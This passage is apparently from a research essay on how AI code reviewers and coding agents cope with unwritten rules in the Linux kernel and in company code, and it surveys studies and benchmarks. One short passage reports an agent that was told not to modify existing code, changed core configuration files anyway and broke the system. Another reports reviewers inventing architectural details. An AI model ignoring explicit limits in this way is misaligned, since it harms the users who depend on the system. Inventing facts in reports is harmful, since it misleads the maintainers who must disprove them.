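The z statistic measures how far the observed share lies above 90%, in standard errors. Suppose 100 places in the kernel use a variable and 99 of them hold a particular lock. Then z = (0.99 − 0.90)/0.03 = 3, which puts the one exception near the top of the list for a programmer to inspect. If 9 places out of 10 hold the lock, there is also one exception, but z is 0 because the share is exactly 90%. If 990 out of 1,000 hold it, the share is still 99%, but z rises to about 9.5 because there are more examples. If 50 out of 100 hold it, z is about −13, and the pairing is probably a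 coincidence.

Engler and colleagues used locks and variables to explain the method and reported results for other kinds of rule. For rules of the form "a call to X must be followed by a call to Y", which include taking and releasing a lock, they found 23 errors in Linux 2.4.1, with 11 false alarms. In one of the errors, a driver took the kernel's global lock and didn't release it if a request ended early. Programmers had copied this mistake, so it appeared in five drivers.

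The search also uncovered a rule the team had not known to look for. One kernel function reported failure by returning an error number encoded as a pointer, which callers had to test for with a routine called `IS_ERR`. One caller tested for null instead, so after a failure it would have written to an arbitrary place in memory. The team then checked all 78 functions whose results at least one caller tested with `IS_ERR`. Among 295 calls, they found five errors, all in callers that used `IS_ERR` on a function that returned null on failure.

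The method assumes that programmers are usually right, as Engler and colleagues state openly. It has more trouble with deliberate exceptions. A thread that is still creating an inode needs no lock, because no other thread can reach the inode yet, but the checker can't distinguish this from a forgotten lock. Copied mistakes count as evidence for the wrong rule, and a rule with only two callers provides too little data for the statistics to be useful. A code model trained on kernel source that includes the same 99 callers probably learns the majority pattern in much the same way, with some of the same weaknesses, but it has the advantage of being able to use the comments as well.

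### Documented rules compared with recorded runs

Lochmann and colleagues measured how far those comments can be trusted. They ran Linux 4.10 in an emulator on a set of file-system tests and recorded every use of 11 kinds of data structure and every lock the kernel took or released. The tests, which normally take three or four seconds, took 34 minutes and produced about 27 million events. The emulated machine had only one processor, so two processors could never access the same data at once. This did not harm the experiment, because the tool, LockDoc, checks which locks a thread holds at each access and can therefore detect a missing lock even when nothing goes wrong.

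In the LockDoc team's example, changing a clock's minutes requires two locks, one for seconds and one for minutes. The recorded code changes the minutes 17 times, once without the minutes lock. The correct rule therefore fits 16 of the 17 cases, or 94%. Two wrong rules fit all 17: that the seconds lock is enough, and that no lock is needed. Choosing the rule that fits the most cases in such a recording would always give the weakest one. LockDoc therefore considers only rules that fit at least 90% of the cases, and among those it picks the one that fits the fewest.

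The team then collected 142 documented rules for five relatively well documented data structures, counting reads and writes separately. The tests exercised 115 of these rules. The kernel always followed 61 of them (53%), sometimes followed 37, and never followed the other 17. For the inode, it always followed only two of 11 rules. In the file that defines the inode, a comment next to one of its locks lists the fields the lock protects as "i_blocks, i_bytes, maybe i_size". In the recorded runs, the kernel held this lock every time it wrote to `i_bytes`, 94% of the time when it wrote to `i_blocks`, and never when it wrote to `i_size`.

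So a model that had memorised all of these comments would have known a set of rules, only about half of which the code consistently followed. The mismatches were not all locking bugs, because kernel developers sometimes save time by deliberately reading a single value without a lock. Some comments were also out of date, because developers had converted three fields to a type that normally needs no lock and had not updated the comments. Lochmann and colleagues could not decide in general whether the documentation or the code was wrong, because the only authority was the developers' combined knowledge. LockDoc listed 52,452 accesses that broke one of the rules it had inferred. At the time of publication, a kernel developer had confirmed one bug among them, the unprotected access to `i_flags`.

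The tool also needed expert knowledge. The researchers had to give it a list of functions to ignore, such as those that create or destroy objects, where skipping the lock is normal. LockDoc also inferred that a lock required by the documentation was unnecessary, because the function that removes an inode from a list changes the inode's two neighbours without holding their locks. The researchers left the question to a kernel expert. Tools that infer invariants for formal proofs have the same difficulty telling a rule from a regularity. The tests also covered only about 31% of the lines in the kernel's main file-system directory, so many rules never came up.

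### Writing the rules down for a machine

Chris Mason, a developer at Meta who created the btrfs file system, wrote a set of prompts for reviewing kernel patches (proposed changes to the code) with Anthropic's model Claude. They include general instructions and files on individual subsystems that describe assumptions built into the code. The prompts serve much the same purpose as the context files that companies write for coding agents.

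In December 2025 the researcher Julia Lawall suggested on the kernel mailing list that developers record the invariants they keep in their heads in a form a program can check. Theodore Ts'o, the ext4 maintainer, replied that Mason's prompts recorded some invariants missing from the kernel documentation, and that the prompts had also worked with Google's Gemini models. He suggested moving them into the kernel's source tree so that each kernel version would come with the rules that apply to it. Mason (2025), in *Re: Follow-up on Linux-kernel code accessibility*, agreed and hoped the material would become ordinary documentation, useful to people as well as models.

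Jonathan Corbet, the editor of the Linux news site LWN, regretted that developers had written this information down only once a machine needed it. Lochmann and colleagues had called for better locking documentation six years earlier and had generated some. Developers may have changed their practice because a new colleague asks about a rule once and remembers it, whereas a model starts each review with only its training and its prompt. Leaving a rule out of the prompt can therefore take up maintainers' time on every patch.

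Lorenzo Stoakes, who works on memory management, warned that subtly wrong invariants would be worse than no documentation, and suggested that expert maintainers should approve them. Mason agreed in January 2026. The maintainers of the scheduler and the network file system NFS had contributed the files on those subsystems, and others had reviewed the details on two more. Where a subsystem's developers were not interested, Mason would include only obviously correct details or not run reviews at all. The LockDoc results support Stoakes's caution, since many of the incorrect rules found were in comments that experts had written.

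Later that month Mason reorganised the prompts so that the model reviews a large patch in smaller pieces and, if the right tool is installed, looks through earlier mailing-list discussions. In *[RFC] AI review prompt updates* (Mason, 2026) he reported that this caught more bugs. The AI reviews on the netdev mailing list are based on these prompts, according to *Running AI Reviews Locally*, netdev's guide for developers of the kernel's networking code.

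### Sashiko's record

Sashiko is the most widely used of these reviewers. In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, Gushchin (2026) announced in March that it was reviewing every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several other lists, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It builds on Mason's prompts but reviews patches in its own series of stages.

Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent kernel bugs, which he identified from later patches with a "Fixes:" tag, a line that names the change a patch corrects. Sashiko found 53% of them. As LWN reported, Gushchin pointed out that human reviewers had missed all 1,000. This follows from how he chose them, since a bug that a reviewer catches before the change goes in never needs a later fix. The result is good evidence that Sashiko adds something to human review, but it can't show whether Sashiko is better than a human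 reviewer, because the sample excludes the bugs that people caught.

In May 2026 LWN reported from a summit of kernel developers that, over 1,500 discussion threads, about 85% of Sashiko's findings were true and about 10% were false positives. On severe findings, its accuracy was almost 97%. These figures measure how often Sashiko's warnings are right, whereas the 53% measures how many bugs it finds. A 2025 LWN article had put the false positives of an earlier attempt at about half. The two counts may use different methods, but the drop from about 50% to 10% is so large that reviews have probably become much more reliable. Some maintainers, including Andrew Morton, already expected patch submitters to read Sashiko's comments and respond.

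Neither set of figures separates broken locking rules from ordinary slips, such as using the wrong variable. The figures also don't measure what Gemini had learned from public code alone, because Sashiko gives it the prompts. Gushchin thought the prompts mattered. *Re: Introduce Sashiko* (Stoakes, 2026) quotes a message in which he said the prompts covered some subsystems well but not others. He wrote that a short list of "high-level concepts which are hard to grasp from the code" could help a lot, both in finding bugs and in avoiding false alarms, and that long documentation might even be counterproductive.

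### Facts about the hardware

Some reviews depend on a fact that is in neither the kernel nor anybody's prompt. Damien Le Moal, who maintains the kernel's code for ATA disks, gave a counterexample in which the hardware specification contradicted the model's reasoning. Some of the specifications that kernel developers rely on are behind paywalls, so a model may have seen neither the document nor a discussion of the relevant passage. The model does have the driver, which shows what earlier programmers did with the device but not always which of those steps the device requires. The ceiling derived in the first section applies here because two devices with different requirements could have the same driver text. Giving the model the specification would let it tell them apart, but more careful reasoning about the text would not.

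*Citation Needed* (Tabba, 2026), a talk proposal for a kernel conference in October, describes a similar failure. Tabba, a Google developer, wrote the review guides for arm64 processors and for KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. On difficult subsystems, Sashiko sometimes based a bug report on an architectural detail that did not exist. The maintainer Marc Zyngier had complained about agents that get "creative about specifications", because their reports are close enough to the truth that somebody has to spend time disproving them. Tabba considers such a report worse than a missed bug.

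Tabba thinks the model guesses where its prompt gives too little information. A better model would guess less, but the prompt is the part that maintainers can fix. Tabba's own guides caught real bugs, but one claim in them was wrong from the start and another became wrong when the code changed. Tabba proposes giving each guide a named owner, citing a specification or source file for every claim, and attaching each rule to a real patch whose correct verdict is known, so that the patch can serve as a test. There is still no automatic way to check that a model with a correct guide reaches the correct verdict.

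### Rules from old discussions and old fixes

Maintainers have little time to write guides, so two research groups tried to extract rules from existing records. In *Learning From Developers*, Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) first looked at ten years of patch reviews for the kernel's memory management. People, not automatic tools, wrote 92.7% of the replies in a sample, and in 2024 about 53% of the sampled patches received no review. Much of the knowledge in those replies appears nowhere in the code or its history, because developers mention it only when discussing a patch.

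Their system, FLINT, uses a language model to turn such discussions into rules, each with a reference to the original message. It produced 5,211 rules from 177 threads, and filtering and merging reduced them to 1,029. One rule concerns code that must always be able to make progress, such as code that writes data to disk to free memory. A programmer must not add a memory request there that might fail, unless there is a fallback. When a new patch arrives, FLINT selects the relevant rules and source code and gives them to the model along with the patch.

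The team tested the system on 21 patches that had introduced a bug, each paired with the patch that later fixed it. So that the models would not have seen the fixes in training, the team used only data from after 1 January 2025, which it treated as the latest training cut-off among the models. It had only a release date for Qwen3-coder, May 2025, so that model may have seen some of the fixes. A second model scored how closely the reported issues matched the actual fix, with 1 for a perfect match. The comparison system received neither the rules nor the additional source code.

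| Model | With rules and source code | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-coder, 30 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The additional material helped two of the five models slightly and made the other three worse. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gains were largest for locking bugs (21%) and for races, in which the outcome depends on timing (14%). On style, design and buffer overflows, the model did better without the material. Lin and colleagues attribute this pattern to the discussions they had collected, which were mostly about concurrency, and to the rules narrowing what the model looks for. They also checked 20 reports from each version by hand and found seven false positives with the rules and eleven without. In samples this small,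 the difference could easily be chance. The 21 bugs were also spread over eight types, so each gain comes from only a few cases.

*TyPatch* (Wang, Li and Li, 2026) starts from past fixes instead, because the mistake a fix corrects often exists elsewhere. A model translates each fix into a small state machine for one kind of object. For a fix that added a missing check after a memory request, the object starts as "maybe null" and becomes "not null" on the path where the check succeeds. Using the object while it is still "maybe null" is a violation. An ordinary analysis program, the same for all rules, then follows such objects through the whole kernel. A fix to a driver for high-speed networking led in this way to the same missing check in a driver for mobile modems.

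Rules that three models wrote from 100 fixes led to 559 distinct bugs in Linux 6.16. Kernel developers have confirmed 121 of them, and the full count rests on the researchers' own reading of the code. Only 7.6% to 8.7% of the initial reports were true, depending on the model. Misunderstood fixes explain few of the false reports. Wang and colleagues compared all 249 rules with the fixes they came from and found that 236 captured the essential relationship. The other 13 produced only 340 of the roughly 14,000 reports, so even when a rule was faithful to its fix, more than nine in ten of the resulting reports were false. A single fix shows that a check was necessary in one place, but not where something else makes the check unnecessary. The analysis program can also misjudge which paths through the code are possible.

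TyPatch cannot handle most of these locking rules because it follows one sequence of events at a time. When a model translated a fix for a concurrent bug into a sequential rule, the rule produced 1,753 reports. The researchers leave concurrent histories to future work.

### How much the supplied rules contribute

Models find hundreds of kernel bugs that experts overlooked. This could be because they already know a good deal about the kernel's unwritten rules, or because somebody has given them the rules. The results from Sashiko and TyPatch don't distinguish between these explanations, because Sashiko uses maintainers' prompts and TyPatch uses developers' fixes.

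FLINT comes closest to a direct comparison, and its results favour the first conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.63 without any rules, almost as much as with them, so it had either learned many of the rules in training or could work them out from the patch. The advantage of supplied rules appeared mainly in locking and races, where one would expect unwritten conventions to matter most, but the evidence for this is thin, and the additional source code may account for part of the advantage. The reports from Tabba and Le Moal suggest the same for hardware, where the facts are least likely to be in public code.

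Most likely, current models can handle a large part of kernel review without help, and supplied rules matter for a smaller part that includes some of the most dangerous bugs. Running Sashiko on the same 1,000 bugs without the subsystem files would test this much better than the existing studies do. Sorting the bugs by whether the rule they broke was written down anywhere at the time would also help.

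### Why kernel repairs are hard to check

Finding a broken rule is easier than repairing the code, because the repair has to respect all the other rules. Google's service syzbot runs Linux around the clock with unusual sequences of requests and reports the crashes. Bai and colleagues analysed 6,946 bugs that syzbot had reported and developers had since fixed. They also reviewed the AI agents that attempt such repairs. An agent typically reads the crash report, edits the code, builds the kernel and runs a reproducer, a small program that triggered the original crash. If the crash no longer occurs, the patch counts as a success. Bai and colleagues class these agents as prototypes that handle one bug at a time outside any production process.

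Locking bugs often have no reproducer. In the syzbot data, 44.7% of concurrency bugs had none, compared with 22.4% of other bugs. Where one exists, it may trigger the crash only occasionally. If it did so in, hypothetically, 5% of runs, a patch that changes nothing would still pass ten runs in a row about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and it would take 90 runs to bring that below 1%. An agent that runs the reproducer once or twice would have this problem with any bug that depends on a rare collision.

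A patch can also fix a crash but break a different rule. In one of the survey's examples, a developer fixed a bug in an old network protocol by making the code keep a certain object alive until a connection had closed. Some connections never have such an object, so a second patch had to add an exception for them. No test checked this rule. At least 4.1% of the fixes in the data repaired an earlier fix in the same data, so kernel developers regularly run into rules they did not know or had forgotten. In another 10.3% of cases, the repair belonged outside the directory where the crash occurred, and these bugs took a median of 55 days to fix, compared with 33.

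Fixes to code that controls hardware are even harder to check. About 16% of the fixes touched drivers or sound code, which syzbot tests with emulated devices, so a patch can pass syzbot's tests and still fail on the real device. The Ariane 5 simulations had a similar limitation because they ran without the real guidance units.

Bai and colleagues argue that repair systems should produce missing reproducers and correctness checks instead of assuming that they exist. A written locking rule would supply part of what is missing. Once somebody has established that code must hold `i_mutex` when it changes `i_flags`, a program can check for the lock at every change, as LockDoc did. The check fails the first time a patched kernel breaks the rule, even on a single-processor machine, so testers don't have to wait for two processors to race.

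## Private company code: agents that can read every file and still break the rules

An AI reviewer of kernel patches can draw on decades of public code, fixes and arguments. But a model has probably never seen a company's private code in training, and the reasons behind that code are scattered over chat logs, old tickets and engineers' memories. The company can still let a coding agent read every file in the repository, and several studies from 2026 give an idea of how much that helps.

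### Two agreements that an agent missed

In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on KoCo-Bench, a set of programming tasks from 25 specialised projects in fields such as reinforcement learning and document retrieval. The agent writes a function from a description, and tests hidden from the agent check whether the function is right. The projects can stand in for company code because their conventions are unlikely to be in a model's training data.

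An agent running on the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 19.1% of the tasks. When the team gave it the source code of everything the correct solution depends on, so that it no longer had to search, it solved about 22.9%. Adding summaries of this code, which the agent wrote after exploring the repository, raised the result only slightly further, to about 24%.

One of the failed tasks asked for a function that sets up a retrieval system, which finds passages relevant to a user's question and gives them to a language model. Such a system converts the question and each passage into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The agent's function ran without an error but passed none of the tests, because it broke two of the project's rules for how its parts work together.

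In this project, the code that handles questions inserts each question into a fixed template before computing its embedding. The passages have to go through the same template, or their embeddings can't be compared properly with those of the questions. The agent embedded the passages without the template. Every call succeeded, but the system would have retrieved less relevant passages.

The other agreement was about access to the language model. The agent wrote the routine that calls the model and passed it to the retrieval engine, as the task required. But two other stages, which break up questions and compose answers, look for that routine in a shared registry. The agent never registered it, so those stages would have used a default model without reporting a problem.

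The agent's log contains no search for either agreement and no sign that it suspected a gap. Nothing in the task suggested there was anything to look for.

### Practising on functions that already exist

Jiang and colleagues address this by letting the agent practise first. Their system selects existing functions, mainly those that contain business rules, call many other functions, or are called by many. It hides each function's body and has the agent write it again from a description. A model generates test inputs that exercise more than 80% of the original's lines. The system then runs both versions on these inputs and shows the agent every difference in output. This is differential testing with the original function as the reference system, so its behaviour counts as correct. If the agent still hasn't matched the original after several rounds, the system uses the original code to work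 out what the agent missed.

A model draws lessons from each practice session. Each lesson consists of a rule, the situation it applies to, the evidence for it and a confidence between 0 and 1. The system attaches the lesson to the function it came from. It also copies the lesson along the dependency graph, a map of which functions call each other or use each other's data, wherever a model considers it relevant. When the agent later opens or edits a piece of code, it sees the attached lessons without having to request them.

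With these lessons the agent solved 32.1% of the tasks. The published percentages imply that there were 131 tasks, so the agent solved 42 instead of 25. None of the functions it had practised on were among the test tasks.

The method does assume that existing code is correct, so an old bug can become a lesson. The system also becomes more confident when several sessions produce the same lesson. For confidences *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the combined value is

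1 − (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂)…

Two lessons at 0.7 therefore give 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. This is justified only if the sessions go wrong independently, which is doubtful when the same model writes both lessons. The lessons do seem to have been fairly good. Two engineers rated a random sample of 75 at an average of 4.28 out of 5 for truthfulness, but only 3.62 for how easily the evidence could be traced.

### How much of it was in the code

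Jiang and colleagues say this knowledge exists only in developers' minds and rarely in documentation, comments or source code, but their own example fits that description poorly. The code that handles questions contains the template, and the two other stages contain the registry lookups, so an agent that had opened those files would have seen both. The remedy also draws only on existing functions, without asking developers. Both constraints sat elsewhere in the code, one of the four places where a constraint can sit, and running the program revealed their effects.

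Still, an agent can't tell from the template in the question code whether passages need it too, because some embedding models expect an instruction with the question and none with the passages. The template is a good reason to check, and running the original function will show how the project treats passages.

The team also tested a version that skipped the practice and drew its lessons directly from the source code. It solved 36 tasks (27.5%), keeping 11 of the 17 additional solutions. Reading the code in advance and showing the agent the relevant lesson at the right moment therefore account for about two thirds of the gain, and practice for the rest. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the drop in solved tasks that the knowledge "cannot be recovered through direct source code analysis".

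One might expect stronger models to find such rules without help. The team tried three models and two agent frameworks, the software that lets a model read files and run commands:

| Framework | Model | Alone | With PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.1% | 32.1% |
| SWE-Agent | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.0% | 35.1% |
| OpenHands | Qwen3.6-Plus | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 42.7% |

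GPT-5.5 did worst without the lessons and best with them, which suggests that general ability helps a model use knowledge of the project but doesn't replace it. The size of its gain is less reliable. Without the lessons it scored below DeepSeek-V3.2, which is strange enough to suggest that it worked badly with OpenHands. Changing only the framework raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by about seven points, more than half of its gain from the lessons. The study has no results for later models.

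### Meta's context files

In April 2026 Meta described a similar effort on its own code, a data-processing pipeline with more than 4,100 files. Coding agents had worked slowly on it and often produced code that compiled but was subtly wrong. Meta's engineers had over 50 specialised AI agents read every file and write 59 context files, which are short guides to a project and its rules for coding agents to use. The files are 25 to 35 lines each and record more than 50 patterns that are hard to see from the code.

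Two of Meta's examples illustrate this pattern. The pipeline has two configuration modes that use different field names for the same operation, and a programmer who swaps the names gets wrong output and no error. The code also contains dozens of values marked "deprecated" that programmers must never delete, because the format programs use to store and exchange data depends on them. An agent asked to tidy up the code could easily take the label as permission to remove them. The reason to keep them lies partly in the environment, since the code alone doesn't show which old data is still in use.

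At least some of this knowledge had been written down, although Meta says that only engineers knew it. The AI agents found it by reading files, and Meta reports that the deepest insights came from asking what knowledge was "buried in code comments". An agent busy with one task wouldn't look in those places. This kind of search would not find rules that are known only to engineers, and neither Meta's account nor the PRAXIS experiment shows how many of those there are.

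Meta gives little evidence that the context files help. In a preliminary test on six tasks, agents with the files used about 40% fewer tool calls and tokens (the units of text a model processes), but Meta doesn't report whether the agents' changes were correct more often. The files' quality scores rose from 3.65 to 4.20 out of 5, but other AI agents assigned those scores. Meta also verified that the file paths listed in the context files exist, which is easier than verifying that the rules are true.

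Bakal (2026), in *Knowledge Activation*, describes a second company, Yahoo, which wrote 87 files of this kind. The 67 engineers who answered a survey estimated that the files saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week, which again is evidence only of perceived benefit. Bakal argues that no amount of additional training on public code can supply an organisation's private rules. That is right about the rules themselves, but an agent with access to the repository can evidently work out a good share of them.

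### Controlled tests of context files

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether agents solve more tasks when they have context files. They ran four agents on 300 tasks from popular Python projects, with context files the agents had generated. They also used 138 tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had supplied context files.

The generated files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5 points on the popular projects and 2 points on the others. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences is statistically significant (p = 0.87, 0.37 and 0.21). The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones, by about four points (p = 0.038). Generated files increased costs by 20% to 23%, and developers' files by up to 19%.

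The agents did follow the context files. For example, they used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code when they had a context file, which explains the cost, but they did not solve noticeably more tasks.

The study is less informative about unwritten rules than about context files in general because of how the team prepared the 138 tasks. Many of the original descriptions were too vague to test, so a model rewrote them to specify the expected behaviour precisely. When the team rewrote the tasks from popular projects in the same way, success rates rose by about 15 points. The precise descriptions make the tasks a fairer test of programming, but they may already include information that an agent would otherwise have needed from a context file.

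*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment, run in July, with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 17 tasks from three projects. The agents worked with no context file, with the file in their prompt, or with a set of reference pages they could consult. Over 288 runs, Claude Code solved 53% of its tasks without context and 56% with either the file or the pages. Codex solved 59% without context, 57% with the file and 53% with the pages. The sample is too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri calculates that it would reveal even a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time.

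Khatri examined runs that had failed only a few tests and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge of the project. Some of these cases are less clear. In one, the tests required a program to renew its login token in advance, but the agent's version retried only after a failure. In another, Khatri describes the gap as one of "exact behavioral specification". In both cases, the agent may have missed a requirement that nobody had stated in the task or the context file.

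One effect in Khatri's data does look like the result of missing knowledge. The context file of a project called opshin warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code started the full suite an average of 3.7 times per run without the warning, 2.4 times with it in the prompt and 1.7 times with the reference pages. The comparison covers four tasks and the difference could be chance, but one would expect such a drop when an agent is told a fact it can't easily learn from the code.

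### Whether the models already knew the projects

Meta replied to the academic study in its own article. It pointed out that the tests had used projects such as Django and matplotlib, which models know from training, and said this made context files "redundant noise". Meta argued that such files would give models new information when they worked on private code.

Gloaguen and colleagues found that generated files didn't help on the less popular projects either, which counts against Meta's explanation, although those projects are also public. They also compared tasks from before and after each model's training cut-off and found no consistent difference. That is weak evidence, because a model can know a project well without having seen its latest changes.

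A third test supports part of Meta's argument. When the team deleted all other documentation from the repositories, generated context files raised the success rate by an average of 2.7 points. So the files seem redundant mainly because they repeat what the agent can read elsewhere in the repository, and less because the model remembers their contents from training. A company with poor documentation could benefit even from generated files.

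The question remains open because no published test combines private code, unwritten rules and a measure of correctness. Meta could run one by having agents redo past changes to the pipeline with and without the 59 files. An average over ordinary tasks might also hide the benefit. Suppose that 5% of tasks depend on a rule the agent would otherwise miss, and that the context file prevents half of those failures. The success rate would then rise by 2.5 percentage points. Developers' files produced a gain of about that size in Gloaguen and colleagues' study, and the team could not distinguish it from chance. The file may still be well worth having if the failures it prevents include corrupted data. Maintainers' prompts for kernel reviews similarly focus on what models get wrong.

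### When the rule is written down

A context file also helps only if the agent obeys it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a catalogue of failures by coding agents, describes an agent that was told "Do NOT modify any existing code". It changed core configuration files anyway, and the system would no longer start.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) measured how often agents break written rules. Sharma generated instruction files for 12 Python projects from their existing guidelines and settings, and gave the files to an agent running on GPT-5.2 for 300 tasks. With the rules only in its prompt, the agent's patches broke none of them in 67.0% of cases.

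This is compatible with Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that agents follow instructions, because the projects had many rules, averaging about 66 checks each. If 40 of them apply to a patch and the agent follows each one 99% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all 40 in only 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67% of patches.

ContextCov turns written rules into small programs that check the agent's work. Some intercept commands. For instance, the instruction file for Microsoft's VS Code editor forbids `npm run compile`, and a check can block that command and show the agent the rule as an error message. Others search the code for forbidden patterns or examine which parts of a project use which other parts. The agent had up to five rounds to correct its patch. With these checks, 88.3% of the patches were clean, compared with 50.3% when a second model criticised the patches instead.

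The comparison favours ContextCov because the same checks that guided the agent also decided which patches were clean. The checks also make mistakes. When people reviewed 384 violations the checks had found in existing code, about 17% were false alarms. On the benchmark's own tests, which are a more independent measure, the agent solved 57.3% of the tasks with the checks and 53.0% without them. The rules came from existing documents, so the experiment can't show how well the method would work for rules that somebody first has to discover.

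An agent can also follow the rules and write a worse program as a result. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents build an article-publishing web service from a complete description of its interface. The required behaviour was the same in all 80 versions of the task, but the number of structural rules varied. The simplest versions specified only the web framework. The strictest also required a layered architecture, a particular database and a particular library for accessing it.

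For eight reasonably capable combinations of model and agent framework, the share of behaviour checks passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points from the simplest versions to the strictest. A program that broke a structural rule scored zero, but without that penalty the fall was still 28 points. So the agents mostly used the required structure and database, but their programs worked less well. Requiring a specific database caused the largest drop, 14 to 19 points. The effect varied widely between models, and the strongest combination still passed 79% of the checks under the strictest rules.

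Some failures came from constraints that the task description didn't mention. Half of the logic errors that Dente and colleagues analysed for the model MiniMax-M2.5 occurred because the web framework Fastify rejects certain requests if they have no content. In 20 further tasks, agents had to add a missing feature to an existing project and infer its structural rules from the code. GPT-5.2 solved 50% to 55% of these, and the other models between 13% and 48%. The researchers had no version of these tasks with the rules written out, so the results don't show how much harder the tasks were because agents had to infer the rules.

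These results give companies a reason not to put every known rule into the prompt. Automated checks are probably a better way to enforce rules that a program can test, which leaves the context file for facts that an agent would not otherwise find.

### The same models on public and commercial code

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) allows a more direct comparison between public and private code. Its benchmark includes 731 tasks from public repositories and 276 from 18 private repositories bought from startups. In the paper, Claude Sonnet 4 solves 42.7% of the public tasks and 9.1% of the private ones. These figures may not be comparable, because the paper describes a limit of 50 turns per task, while Scale AI's results page for the benchmark, also titled *SWE-Bench Pro*, gives the same public score for runs with up to 250 turns and no cost limit.

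An earlier comparison by Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, shows a smaller gap. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on public code and 17.8% on commercial code, and GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. With this many tasks, the margin of error for each difference is a little over five points, so GPT-5's drop is probably real, but Claude Opus 4.1's could be chance.

Both scores have since risen a great deal. OpenAI, which has audited the benchmark for faulty tasks, reports that the best result on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, reported Scale AI's results on the commercial tasks as of 14 September 2026. GPT-5.4 solved 43.4% of them, almost three times as many as GPT-5 but 15.7 percentage points below its own score on the public tasks. Muse Spark 1.1 led on both sets, with a gap of 10.0 points between the two.

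GPT-5 scored about 35% lower on commercial code than on public code, and GPT-5.4 about 27% lower, so the relative gap has narrowed somewhat. Unwritten company rules may explain part of the gap, but models may also have seen the public repositories in training, and the startups' tasks may be harder. People added detailed requirements to the task descriptions in both sets, so the tasks probably contain fewer unwritten rules than an agent would face in a real company. Scale AI also holds 858 unpublished tasks from a separate group of public repositories. If models do as well on those as on the published tasks, familiarity with the published tasks is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

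## Coding benchmarks and maintainers: requirements missing from the task description

The gap between public and commercial code is a difference in benchmark scores, which are the share of tasks in which a model's code passes hidden tests. Those tests sometimes check for requirements that the task description doesn't mention. A model that fails them may have missed a rule that an experienced developer would have known, or a detail that nobody could have guessed.

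### How a bug report becomes a graded task

SWE-bench, released in 2023, set the pattern for the later SWE-Bench Pro. It contains issues, which are bug reports and feature requests, from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue is paired with the pull request that resolved it, meaning the change that a developer proposed and the project accepted. The model receives the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, and writes its own fix without seeing the tests used to check it.

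One set of tests fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code. A second set passes on both, so it checks whether the model's code has broken something that used to work. The model gets credit only if its code passes every test in both sets.

The author of the original pull request wrote tests for one particular solution and knew its function names, but the person who reported the problem wrote before that solution existed. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove tasks with resulting mismatches between the tests and the problem reports. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of new models.

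### A function name that nobody could know

Some mismatches remained after the review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests enforced implementation details that the description didn't give. In 26 (18.8%), the tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention. The other seven flawed tasks had various problems.

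One of the 49 comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its pyreverse program draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user had complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds, and wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation` and imported it at the top of a test file. If a model's solution has no function with that name in the expected place, it fails even if it draws the diagrams correctly, because Python stops with an import error before running any test in the file.

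An agent could not have found this name by reading the repository, running pyreverse, inspecting the machine or asking the user. The name isn't an implicit constraint in the sense used here, because pyreverse would work just as well if the function were called something else. Failing this task is therefore not evidence that a model misunderstood pylint.

In another task, users had publicly reported the missing requirements, but the task description left them out. SymPy, a mathematics library, has a function that finds numbers *x* for which *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. If *a* is a multiple of *p*, then *x* = 0 is a solution, and the task description covers only the function's failure to find it. The developer had resolved this issue and two others in one pull request, which also made the function work when *p* is not prime. The tests cover all three issues. OpenAI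 reports that models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two issues.

### What the flaws imply for scores

A model that can neither guess nor remember the missing details would fail all 82 flawed tasks and could solve at most 418 of the 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so the leading models had little room left to improve without guessing or remembering those details.

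This limit is approximate. The seven tasks with miscellaneous problems may not lack any information, and without them the limit would be 85%. OpenAI called the flawed tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so a model might still solve some of them by a lucky guess. The 362 tasks outside the audit may contain similar flaws, but o3 solved them consistently, so any such flaws evidently did not stop it.

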